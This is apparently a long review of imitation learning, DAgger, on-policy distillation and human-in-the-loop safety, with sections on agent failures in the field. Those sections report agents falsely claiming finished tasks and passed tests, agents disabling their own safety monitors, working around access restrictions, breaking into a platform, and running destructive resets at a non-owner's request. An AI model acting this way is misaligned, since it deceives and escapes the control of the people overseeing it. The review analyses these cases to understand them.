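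Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. If all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. The new policy therefore reduces the number of survivors from 100 to 80. The model's AUC for predicting survival rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

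Conversely, if doctors give a preventive drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack and the drug works, these patients do about as well as everyone else, and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful radiotherapy model and withdraw the useful heart model.

Calibration is a different check, which tests whether, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model in the radiotherapy example would fail this check, because only 20% of the fast group now survive. The model in the heart drug example would fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model stays calibrated after deployment only if doctors treat patients as before or the changes in treatment have no effect, so a model that improves decisions must lose its calibration.

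Their proofs cover a simple case, with a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. In simulations, models could be harmful yet look successful without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, so it is unknown how often hospitals deploy such models. They recommend testing a model with a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares patient outcomes between the two groups.

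For some decisions, even the outcomes can't reveal a mistake. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies, so the outcome matches the prediction even if the prediction was wrong. If a hospital trains its next model on these deaths, any mistake becomes part of the data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that such a loop can hide medical progress. If a model excludes a group of patients from treatment with an artificial lung, later improvements to the machine never show up in that group's survival.

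### Agents in the field

Software carries out a language agent's output, often within seconds, without a doctor or dispatcher having to act on it. When such an agent fails, the model may have learned by imitation what people do without learning their reasons. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles by whatever means worked. The instructions may have been unclear. Or the operator may have given the agent access it should not have had, which explains why the failure was possible but not why the agent attempted the action.

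A developer could separate the first two causes by putting saved copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning into the same situation, and could test the third by rewriting the instructions. Field reports rarely include such tests, so the causes suggested below are mostly inferred from the circumstances.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), set up six agents with their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper's eleven case studies include agents leaking private information, running destructive commands and obeying people who had no authority over them.

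In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave the agent a secret, a made-up password, and later pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email and eventually proposed resetting its whole email client, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and did so again when the agent asked a second time. The reset left the agent without access to its mail, and the agent never properly checked that the secret was gone.

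Weak safeguards explain much of this. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, comes with advice against letting outsiders communicate directly with an agent, which the experimenters chose not to follow. A delete button would also have made the reset unnecessary. The agent may have given in so readily to a persistent stranger because its training rewarded helpfulness, but the case provides no evidence of this.

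In another failure, an agent asked to "check your email and respond when appropriate" kept answering the same messages. The experimenters first told it to work out its own way of tracking its replies, and finally restricted it to unread mail. The original instruction would have been clear enough to a human assistant, who would have known that one reply is enough. The agent either lacked this piece of common sense or had no reliable record of what it had already done.

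In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Imitation could produce this, because the words "I have deleted the file" usually follow a deletion in human records, and a model can learn to write them at the point where they normally come, even when it has not deleted the file. Reinforcement learning could also produce it, if the grader read the agent's report and did not inspect the computer.

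The agents also relied too much on their owners. They had tools for working on their own, such as scheduled tasks, but rarely used them and kept asking for detailed instructions. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to persist regardless of the consequences.

Shapira and colleagues state that they wanted to show that serious vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, not to estimate how often failures occur. Since the participants were trying to cause failures, the number they found is weak evidence of how common failures are in ordinary use.

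In a 2025 trial by Anthropic and the company Andon Labs, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time asked them to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests, and thought that better instructions and business tools could fix many of the problems. Imitation better explains the invented payment account, because payment requests normally include account details and a predictor will supply some. The trial measured the failures' combined cost, but one shop run by one model can't show how much each cause contributed.

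### Counting errors in recorded runs

Some researchers review large numbers of recorded runs and mark each wrong step. Because they know how many runs they reviewed, they can calculate error rates, but these apply only to the test tasks they used.

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempt 2,017 command-line tasks twice each. A larger model checked every step and flagged 12,746 as wrong. Eight recurring kinds of error made up 52.1% of the flagged steps, and at least one of the eight occurred in 75.4% of the tasks. The most frequent was making false claims about tests, such as reporting that a program passes tests the agent never ran. This resembles the false reports in *Agents of Chaos*, and the same two explanations apply.

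The figures can't show whether an agent's errors would lead to further errors if left uncorrected, because the larger model replaced each wrong step with a corrected one before the run continued. The researchers discarded runs in which it failed to find a correction.

Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, examined runs by Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks without correcting its errors, using GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. The model made at least one error in 83.7% of runs, and 19.5% of all steps were wrong. It later recovered from 18.7% of the wrong steps. On the harder benchmark, it corrected every error in only 3.4% of the runs that contained any. Recovery was possible but uncommon, at least for this small model.

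Both analyses use another language model to judge what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, warn that the step-by-step signals used to train agents may rest on the same assumptions as those used to evaluate them. An agent could then score better in both training and evaluation without getting better at the task. They also report that the software around a model often limits how long a task it can finish, and say it is still unclear how much of an agent's success or failure is due to the model itself. An error count for one model in one piece of software combines the effects of the model and the software.

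### Do agents overlook their own errors?

Li and Cai cite a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognizing errors from elsewhere. Some difference is likely even without bias, because agents usually avoid mistakes they can easily recognize, so the ones they do make tend to be hard for them to see. This tendency can't explain why models corrected the same false statement more readily in a user's message than in their own reply, but the evidence of bias is weaker for long tasks with tools.

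Detecting an error may not be the main difficulty. *BenchTrace* (2026) had agents reflect on a failed attempt and then tested whether they avoided the same failure. Nearly all recognized that something had gone wrong, but this did not predict whether they would do better next time. Agents avoided the failure significantly more often only when they had detected it, identified the step that went wrong and explained the cause correctly. Those that identified the step but did not explain the cause correctly tended to avoid the failure less often. These are correlations, so more capable agents may just be better at both diagnosing and avoiding failures. Still, the results suggest that warning an agent of an error will not help much unless it can also work out the cause.

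### Incidents that companies disclosed

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by their own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. OpenAI reported two cases in which agents switched off or weakened safety monitoring during coding work. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

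Getting around restrictions is consistent with reward-driven persistence but doesn't prove it, because a model could also learn the habit from programmers' written accounts of working around obstacles. Training records are better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI reviewed how it had trained its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the intended tools were missing or broken, and that some had received positive rewards after doing so. That makes reward a more likely cause of the break-in than imitation, though OpenAI says only that training may have reinforced such behavior.

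Researchers can also investigate an incident's cause by replaying it with one thing changed. In September, Anthropic did this with a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real system during a cybersecurity exercise. The model might have mistaken the system for a simulation, so Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real. The model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so a mistaken belief about the setting can't fully explain its behavior. Anthropic also found that in all of these incidents the models kept to the exercise they had been given, which fits persistence at an assigned task better than pursuit of some other goal.

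Known incidents don't give a failure rate without the total number of runs. Ten incidents would mean a rate of one in a thousand over 10,000 runs, but one in ten million over 100 million runs. The number of known incidents is also too low by an unknown amount. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

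## Trials of interactive correction and other training on the model's own behavior

Developers can run a model during training, collect the situations its own actions lead to, and train it on those, rather than waiting for incidents to reveal them. The guidance can come from an expert's corrections, a stronger model's rating of each token, or a score for the result.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, the standard algorithm for interactive correction. It works as follows:

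1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the record by behavior cloning.
2. Run a mixture of expert and learner. At each step, carry out the expert's action with probability β and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every situation the run reached, including those where the learner acted.
4. Add these situations and answers to the dataset, and keep everything already in it.
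5. Retrain the policy on the whole dataset, reduce β, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. β might halve each round or drop to zero after the first. The classical guarantee that loss grows as μH holds only if the average β over all rounds approaches zero. Otherwise the expert keeps correcting the learner's course, and the dataset never includes the states the learner would reach on its own.

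DAgger targets distribution shift directly, because the learner's own actions increasingly decide which situations enter the dataset. It can also expose a false cause. In the copycat example of the car at a red light, a rule that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one of the 300 recorded steps. If the cloned car then drives the same scene and never moves off, the expert's answers are still to brake for 200 steps and accelerate for 100, but the car's previous action is always to brake. The rule is wrong on 100 of these new steps, which brings its errors to 101 of the 600 steps in the combined dataset, while a policy based on the traffic light fits all 600.

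The expert's answers still can't reveal a fact the learner has no way to observe, such as the clerk's phone call. However, the expert could tell the assistant to have somebody phone.

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only to copy the person's own laps did not improve with more of them, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. The DAgger policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

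In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its games contained no examples of escaping. DAgger's players also got stuck, but the expert supplied the correct action for those positions, and they learned to jump. Halving β each round worked slightly better than dropping it to zero at once (an average distance of 3,030 compared with 2,980). Ross and colleagues suggest that early learners acting alone filled the dataset with copies of the same stuck position. In a third test, reading handwritten words, DAgger raised character accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%. Mistakes spread little in this task because the learner's guess for the previous letter was the only input that depended on its own output.

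*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained robot policies to retrieve objects from clutter, using 26,373 expert answers for each policy. Policies succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes when the expert answered in situations it had reached itself, and in 87.8% when it answered in situations a learner had reached. Collecting 111,555 answers in the expert's own situations raised success from 66.7% to only 78.8%, while three rounds of DAgger with the same total reached 90.7%. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round.

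### Letting the expert take over

Papers on language models usually call the expert a teacher and the learner a student. Standard DAgger is awkward for training these models because it never carries out the teacher's answer to a situation the student reaches, so nobody finds out whether that answer would have helped complete the task. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, instead let the teacher finish the run.

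The student starts to repair a fault in a software project. At a turn picked at random between 0 and 30, a stronger expert model takes over and continues until the end. The expert receives the whole history, converted to its usual format, and is not told that another model wrote the first part. The project's tests then check the repair. Training uses only the runs that pass, and within them only the expert's turns as targets. The student's turns stay in the input, so the model learns to continue from them without learning to reproduce them. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for the fault without finding it. The expert then found it, wrote a repair and tested it.

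Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far cloned students drift from their expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the same 10 tasks to Claude and to two students fine-tuned on its runs. A separate network turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers calculated the distance between the students' and the expert's distributions of these lists. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed low. Distribution shift therefore grew during a run, even though the students had learned from the same expert. But a history can differ from the expert's without being worse, so the measurement doesn't show that errors grew at the same rate.

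The tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. The benchmark no longer measures the best models well, but it is still useful for comparing two training methods within one study. Compared with cloning complete expert runs, training with takeover runs raised the success rate by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 39.0% of the tasks after training on 961 takeover runs and 961 complete expert runs, 4.6 percentage points more than after training on 2,000 complete expert runs.

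Adding more expert runs raised its score to 40.0%. A rival model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, scored 36.4% in Lauffer and colleagues' evaluation, but its developers had published 40.2%, so the details of an evaluation can matter as much as the training method. The comparison with their own student is better evidence, since it scored 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert runs and 40.0% after training on 2,961 runs of both kinds.

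Training on its own actions did surprising damage to the larger student. It solved 31.2% of the tasks before this training and only 31.8% after training on both its own turns and the expert's. Training it only on complete runs of its own made it much worse, even though every run had passed the tests. The smaller student's performance changed little when it was trained on its own actions.

A repair can pass its tests even if some of the steps towards it were not sensible. On easy tasks, for example, an agent can read the same file over and over and still succeed. The researchers therefore removed every run that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This filter removed only 3.6% of the larger student's takeover runs, but without it the student scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. The filter removed 8.5% of the smaller student's takeover runs.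 On SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark, the smaller student solved 13.3% of the tasks before training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it.

Training already excluded the student's turns, so these loops probably caused harm through the expert's turns. The expert is also a predictor, so it may continue a loop if it takes over in the middle of one. A human expert would be less likely to.

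Takeovers in turns 16 to 30 led to slightly better results than takeovers in turns 0 to 6 (32.6% and 31.0%). The difference is only eight tasks, so it is weak evidence that longer student openings are more useful. The openings also go out of date, because they show where the student's actions led before this training. Developers could collect new ones after each round of training, as DAgger does.

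### Asking the expert at every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm. The teacher, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, wrote an action at every turn, whether or not the software carried it out. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. After each round, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's action at every turn of the runs that had ended in a valid submission.

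The teacher's share of turns, β, was 1.0 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the other three. Even in the last three rounds, the student had only a 6.4% chance (0.4³) of controlling any given three turns in a row. The students did much better than under cloning, but this was a mild version of DAgger because they rarely got far from the teacher's course. In a second version, the student controlled up to the first 40 turns and the teacher controlled the rest. This resembles the takeover method, except that the student also learned from the teacher's suggestions for its own turns.

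The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each student solved. It covers 466 of the 500 tasks, because the others would not run in the researchers' software.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
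| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Mixture at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixture beat on-policy distillation, the strongest of the older methods, by 3.9 points (18 tasks) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (17 tasks) for the larger. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so either lead alone could be largely due to chance, though seeing the same order in both students makes that less likely. On 100 further tasks from the collection used for training, the leads were 1 and 3 tasks.

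The advantage over cloning is larger but harder to interpret, because the two methods differ in the amount and selection of data as well as in the situations it covers. The cloned students learned from 684 teacher runs that had passed the tests. The mixture drew on 2,560 runs, excluding those without a valid submission but keeping those that failed the tests. The robot experiment is better evidence that situations matter, because it held the number of answers equal.

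To measure drift, Li and colleagues had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and compared its next-token probabilities with the teacher's on the text of those runs. During cloning, the average difference, measured as KL divergence, fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With the mixture, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Continued training on the teacher's runs made the student agree less with the teacher on the student's own runs, which is what distribution shift would produce.

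### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole text itself. The teacher then reads it and gives the probability with which it would have written each token at that point. In the common version that Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, analyze, the signal for a token is

log q(token) − log π(token),

where q is the teacher's probability and π the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is ln 0.1 = −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47, and training makes it more likely. The teacher never has to write an answer, but the developers need its probabilities, which providers of closed models often don't release.

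This version judges each token separately and ignores its effect on the text that follows. If a false premise in the second line leads to nonsense in the twentieth, the training signal for the premise doesn't reflect the nonsense. Counting later effects would be more accurate in principle, but Fu and colleagues show that it makes training much noisier. In the worst case, the variance of the update grows with the fourth power of the text's length instead of the square.

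On-policy distillation has spread quickly. Fu and colleagues cite developers' reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe it or closely related methods, and *Pass the Baton* (2026) calls it standard in post-training. In Fu and colleagues' own trials, it raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%, still far below the teacher's 56.0%. On ALFWorld's text-based household tasks, it raised the same model's success rate from 21.9% to 90.6%, compared with the teacher's 95.3%.

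Such gains seem to conflict with the theorem of Foster and colleagues that no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem when the teacher is deterministic and the student can represent it. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher's random slips explain the difference. Suppose a good teacher takes a random action on a share η of its steps, and the student should match the teacher without the slips. A recorded run of H steps contains no slip with probability (1 − η)ᴴ. In the worst case, only these clean runs are informative, so the number of runs cloning needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)ᴴ. With η = 1%, this factor is about 3 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

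If the student instead acts without slips and asks the teacher what to do at each step, a bad answer spoils only one example and doesn't send the run off course. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed then grows no faster than the square of H. In their experiments, a version of on-policy distillation based on this analysis did about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean and much better when it was noisy. One test was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the teacher's answers corrupted, and another used school mathematics problems. The main theorems assume that the learner knows how often and in what way the teacher slips. An extension drops this assumption for a deterministic expert, but only if slips are not too frequent or too concentrated on one action, so it doesn't cover a teacher that keeps making the same mistake.

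### When the teacher has to continue a bad start

On-policy distillation keeps the student from facing unfamiliar situations in use, but during training the teacher has to judge continuations of text that it would not have written. Wang and colleagues, who had compared students' predictions after their own reasoning with those after their teachers' reasoning, found the same growing divergence in the teachers' predictions. They call it reversed exposure bias.

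*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a teacher model with 4 billion parameters could finish answers that a student model with 0.6 billion had begun. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, until it did hardly better than the student. The training signal also became less useful later in the answer. Training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing.

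Another possible reason why late tokens teach little is that the student has little left to learn there. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that teacher and student disagree most in the early part of an answer, and conjectures that students are worse at making a plan than at carrying it out. But *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated right answers from wrong ones, and found that the teacher's ability to finish correctly fell markedly with the length of the student's part only in the wrong ones. This suggests that the teacher's guidance is unreliable after a mistake, at least in failed attempts.

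A predictor that judges a student's output can share the fault it is supposed to correct. Fu and colleagues give the example of a student that falls into a loop and repeats the same words. Once the loop has started, the teacher also gives the repeated words a high probability, because more repetition is the most likely continuation. The training signal therefore doesn't discourage the loop.

*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports the most worrying result, in which an already capable student was trained only on problems it had got wrong. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on held-out problems fell. This is probably because the teacher rated each token as a continuation of a flawed solution, so the student learned to continue flawed solutions more as the teacher would. As with the robot arm whose best predictor never moved, improvement on the training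 measure did not bring better performance.

Several remedies keep the teacher closer to familiar text:

- *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses the whole answer when the student succeeds and only an early part when it fails.
- *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gives a token less weight the more teacher and student have disagreed before it. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps, but only from 48.0% to 49.7% by the end, so it mainly saved time.
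- Wang and colleagues go back to the last sound step before the student strayed and have the teacher continue from there. They then attach the teacher's continuation to the student's faulty text, so that the student learns to notice and repair the fault. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

Other failures come from how developers calculate the comparison between student and teacher. Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, used a version in which the update becomes enormous if the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher favors. Their student scored 35.1% in school mathematics after plain on-policy distillation, compared with 30.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it solved only 22.9% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 26.9%. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026),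 in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, compared several versions on mathematics problems. The usual version raised a student's average from 41.3% to 46.8%, while another reduced it to 1.4%. Their own version, which treats tokens differently where the teacher strongly disagrees, reached 49.9%.

Proposed fixes can also fail. Fu and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student over the teacher's most likely tokens instead of only the token the student wrote, and their student's average in mathematics rose from 36.4% to 41.7%. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, tried this kind of comparison with the same student and teacher, but their student averaged 33.4%, compared with 37.2% for the one-token version. They attribute the problem to rescaling the probabilities of the chosen tokens to add up to 1. The rescaled comparison leaves out how much probability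 the student gives to all other tokens, and this amount kept growing during training. Including that probability in the comparison raised the average to 38.7%. Fu and colleagues also kept the student from sampling very unlikely tokens during training, which may be why they avoided this problem.

Most of these trials used math problems and student models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They show that the method is easy to get wrong, but they don't show how often large developers, who can test many versions, have the same difficulty.

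### Replacing the expert with a score

Reinforcement learning needs no expert, only a test or a judge to score each attempt. The table compares it with the other methods.

| Method | Who chooses the situations | Who supplies the target | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | The expert | The expert, through its recorded actions | Expert runs, collected once |
| DAgger | The learner, with a shrinking share for the expert | The expert, in every situation reached | An expert on call throughout training |
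| Expert takeover | The learner up to the switch, then the expert | The expert, through its actions after the switch | An expert to finish every run, and tests to select runs |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | The teacher, through its probability for each token | New runs in every round, and access to the teacher's probabilities |
| Training on one's own successes | The learner | The learner, through its actions in runs that pass | Many attempts, and a reliable test |
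| Reinforcement learning | The learner | A score for the learner's own actions | Many attempts per task, and a reliable score |

Reinforcement learning fixes some faults that expert correction does not. An expert who knows where the prize is never shows how to search for it, but a learner rewarded for finding it can discover that searching helps. The learner can also become better than any available expert. Because it experiences the results of its own actions, it may also unlearn false beliefs about them, as the retrained models did in the toy games.

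Reinforcement learning from test results lacks a signal about individual steps. An expert can point out that the agent edited the wrong file on turn 12 and name the right one, whereas a failed test shows only that something in the run went wrong. In GRPO, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used for comparison, the model attempts each task eight times, and training favors the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to favor. For a task that the model solves 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 85% of groups (0.98⁸).

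On-policy distillation still provides a signal for such tasks, but the student's text is most often flawed on these tasks, and the teacher's guidance is least reliable. An expert that takes actions itself has an advantage here because it can turn a failing run into a successful one, which the student can then learn from.

The trials gave conflicting results on how much a model can learn from its own runs without an expert. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning barely improved the agents, from 11.2% to 11.6% and from 7.7% to 8.2%. On ALFWorld, it improved Fu and colleagues' teacher, which had started as the same model as their student, from 21.9% to 95.3%. ALFWorld's household tasks are much simpler than software repair, so early successes are easier to find. Li and colleagues also trained the reinforcement learner on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other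 methods, so their result is weak evidence of what it could do with more tasks and computing power.

The damage that Lauffer and colleagues observed is not direct evidence against reinforcement learning either, because their student copied only its successful runs. In theory, copying successes favors actions that make success more likely and leaves the frequency of useless ones unchanged. In a finite sample, however, a run in which an agent reads one file 20 times contributes 20 nearly identical examples of a useless action. Reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of actions that are common in failed runs. But as Lauffer and colleagues point out, it would still reward the repeated reads in a run that passed, unless the score also depended on the steps the agent took.

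The methods also work in sequence. On ALFWorld, reinforcement learning produced a capable agent, which then served as the teacher for on-policy distillation. With Fu and colleagues' best version of distillation, the student succeeded in 97.7% of attempts, slightly more than its teacher. The same student learned mathematics from a second teacher during the same training, although its gains there were smaller. A developer can therefore train separate experts by trial and error where a good measure of success exists, then combine their skills in one model through distillation.

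## Safety limits of the fixes

The office assistant has to open the merge screen before anyone can show it how to back out. This is harmless on a copy of the firm's accounts, which can be restored, but on the live accounts the assistant may have merged two suppliers' records before anyone corrects it. Similarly, a car must drift to the edge of the road, possibly with other people around, before it can learn how to return.

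DAgger's standard mixing rule carries out the learner's action with probability 1 − β, even if that action is highly unsafe (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018, *EnsembleDAgger*). Raising β, the probability that the expert acts instead, makes training safer but less useful.

A network can learn to predict which movements will end in an accident only from examples of accidents, so researchers usually generate these in simulation. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) built a robot that learns household tasks from a single video of a person. They used a simulator to train a separate network for each kind of failure, such as a collision or a lost grip. The real robot tries movements close to the person's, prefers those with the lowest predicted risk, and returns to an earlier position if none seems safe.

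Simulation protects only against failures that somebody thought to simulate, and much of what language agents do is hard to simulate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could cover everything clients need.

### When a person takes over

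In standard DAgger, a human expert steers a car that often doesn't respond. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this is dangerous and also spoils the data. People steer by watching the effect of their last movement. If software keeps replacing their actions with its own, the car seems to react late, and they start to steer differently than usual.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person watching it sees danger. The person then takes the wheel, drives back to safety without interruption, and returns control. Only these recoveries enter the training data.

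Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds as the person's share of control shrank. On a real car, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. But each method drove only about a kilometer, and the researchers warn against reading much into the counts. Even the road test was partly a controlled setting, because the stationary vehicles existed only in software and a safety driver sat ready throughout.

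The researchers also used the takeovers to measure risk. The learner was an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, and they measured its uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs. They averaged the uncertainty at the last quarter of the takeovers and used the result as a safety threshold. Uncertainty did indicate danger in this task, since in simulation the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometer when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it.

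The method depends on the person's attention and speed. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable wherever a human can't quickly recognize a dangerous situation and react to it.

### When the software requests help

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a second network to monitor the learner. In their method, SafeDAgger, this network predicts whether the learner's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert takes over, and only those situations enter the training data. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer queries to the expert than DAgger, and its cars completed more laps without a crash.

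The safety of Zhang and Cho's method is limited by the accuracy of its second network. It also depends on what counts as a difference between the learner's actions and the expert's. Zhang and Cho compared steering angles but ignored the brake, so a learner that steered correctly but failed to brake for a stationary car would have passed the check.

Menda and colleagues object to using a single limit everywhere, since a small steering error is serious beside a wall and harmless on an empty road. Their method, EnsembleDAgger, lets the learner act only if two conditions hold:

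(learner's average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ and variance of the ensemble's actions ≤ χ,

where τ and χ are limits that the developer chooses. The second condition assumes that experts avoid danger. If they do, dangerous situations are rare in their data, and networks with little data to go on tend to disagree. In simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, this rule made training safer and produced better policies than earlier versions of DAgger. It doesn't save the expert much work, however. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on the method, describes an expert who supplies an action at every step, which at least avoids a delay when the expert has to take over.

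Familiar situations can be dangerous too, as when a robot moves a fork towards someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore also estimates risk, as one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task from its current position. The robot requests help if a situation is unfamiliar or risky. The operator chooses how often the robot should request help, for example on 1% of steps, and the software sets the limits for unfamiliarity and risk to match.

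One study compared several methods on a simulated task of picking up a ring and placing it over a peg. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers.

| Method | Who starts a takeover | Human actions per training run | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Nobody | None | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | Software | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
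| LazyDAgger | Software | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Software | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger did best, but it used about twice as many human actions per successful training run as HG-DAgger. More data can't fully explain the result, because a version without the novelty test used 35.1 human actions per run and succeeded alone only 49 times. The last column, which matters most for safety, shows that with LazyDAgger the robot failed in 9 of 20 attempts even with a person on call, presumably because the software requested help at the wrong moments or took control back too soon.

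Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, the participants did nothing but watch, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants played a memory game until a robot requested help, and the robots completed 9.2. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22 times, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the robots completed only 3.0. Well-timed requests can therefore work better than constant watching, at least in short sessions where failures have no consequences.

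None of these signals would have stopped the assistant from paying the fraudster. Changed bank details appear regularly in the clerk's logs, so the screen is familiar. The estimated risk is low because every recorded payment of this kind went to the right supplier. An ensemble can reveal questions that the data leave open, but here the logs clearly support the wrong answer. Every network trained on them learns that a tick comes next, so the networks agree.

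### What a human corrector can miss

Someone has to notice an error before correcting it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that people may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. An accountant who would never set up a fraudulent payment can still approve one when each step looks routine. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked twice before resetting its email client, but the person who approved the reset wasn't the owner, who lost access to the mail.

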